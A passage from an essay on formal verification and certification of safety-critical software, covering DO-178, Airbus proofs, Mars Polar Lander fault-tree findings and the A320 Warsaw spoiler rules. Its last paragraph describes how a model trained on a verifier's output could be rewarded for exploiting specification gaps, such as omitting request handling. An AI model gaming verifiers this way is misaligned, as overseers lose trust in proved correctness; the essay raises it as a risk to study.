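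*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, which Brown, Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2010 while the supplement they were working on was still a draft, explains that proving every requirement gives "no guarantee that a requirement has not been forgotten". A team that cannot show that its set of requirements is complete must go back to measuring structural coverage. Every team must still test the finished program. Engineers must also review each formal statement against the ordinary-language requirement it came from, and show that the compiler preserved whatever they proved about the source code.

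Airbus has used proof in place of some tests on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. An engineer writes preconditions and postconditions for each function during design, another step produces the C code, and a tool tries to prove that the code matches those conditions. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than testing each function, mainly because the proofs are easy to repeat after a change. The high-level requirements are still in ordinary language, and Airbus checks them by testing. Proof thus covers what each function should compute, but not higher-level decisions such as what counts as having landed.

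Moy and Ledinot also state that nobody had died because of "faulty implementation of software requirements" in the two decades since the 1992 version of the standard. That is an impressive record for implementation, but the claim as worded excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement.

DO-178 sets objectives for software and the evidence about it, but does not prescribe how to develop the software. Code from a language model would have to meet the same objectives as code from an engineer if the standard were applied in the same way. Compilers are a precedent, because developers seldom qualify them, which takes too much work, and instead rely on overlapping checks of their output. The precedent does not apply if a language model also writes the requirements, because the code and the requirements can then share a mistake, as they did for the gripper that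 never opened.

### Requirements that start from a hazard

Engineers can look for missing requirements by starting with the harm they want to prevent. In fault-tree analysis, a form of hazard analysis, they put an unwanted event at the top of a diagram and trace its possible causes, then the causes of those, until they reach ones that a requirement or a test can address.

For Mars Polar Lander, the top event might be "engines stop above the ground". One cause would be a false touchdown signal, which could come from a broken sensor, a jolt or an old reading still in memory. Engineers could write a requirement for each of these, such as clearing the memory at 40 metres to remove an old reading. The A320 needs at least two fault trees, one for "spoilers extend in flight" and one for "aircraft cannot brake after landing". The Warsaw rules address the first. Working through the second would lead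 engineers to ask when an aircraft on the ground might fail to meet the rules' conditions.

The lander investigation offers some evidence that fault-tree analysis works. While the board was using a fault tree, engineers found another software error. If the main radio receiver failed during the landing, the lander was supposed to wait for a set time without commands and then switch to its spare. But the countdown could not proceed until the failed receiver had received a command. Design and code reviews missed the error, and so did the tests, because each test sent post-landing commands before simulating the failure. JPL recommends considering a fault-tree analysis before planning tests.

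A fault tree includes only causes that the people building it know about. A test on 16 June 1997 showed that unfolding the lander's legs could set off the touchdown sensors. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code without considering that result, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The board therefore also asks for a written description of how every hardware input to the software behaves, and for engineers who know the hardware to attend the reviews.

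### Can people find what a proof leaves out?

Supporters of formal methods argue that proof moves the remaining risk to parts that people can examine. The study of distributed systems is good evidence for this. The components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, compared with tens of thousands in each system. The researchers' tests for those components detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no bugs in the code linking it to the network and disk. Specifications are also usually shorter than programs, which makes them easier to review.

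The opposing argument is that a reviewer can examine only what is written, and the dangerous cases are the ones nobody thought to write down. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, from Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, calls formal verification a great starting point but argues that code is only as solid as the assumptions of its implementors, human or language model, and that specifications are rarely complete. The Warsaw rules are short and look sensible, and finding their flaw required someone to imagine a bank, a tailwind and a late second contact in the same landing.

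The other cases fit this argument less well because someone knew about the omission. IronFleet's developers knew that their specification did not cover repeated requests. One group of engineers had seen the lander's false signals, and another had written the rule that would have made them harmless. Better reviews and records could have caught both omissions, and a checker could then have enforced the rule. Warsaw is the stronger warning because a reviewer could not have learned from the formal rules where to look.

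Reinforcement learning weakens the case for proof in another way. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs partly to redundancy. A proved property fails only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. That is unlikely when the people writing the code gain nothing from such a match, but a model trained on the verifier's output is rewarded for one. Given IronFleet's specification, for example, the model could omit the handling of repeated requests without lowering its reward.
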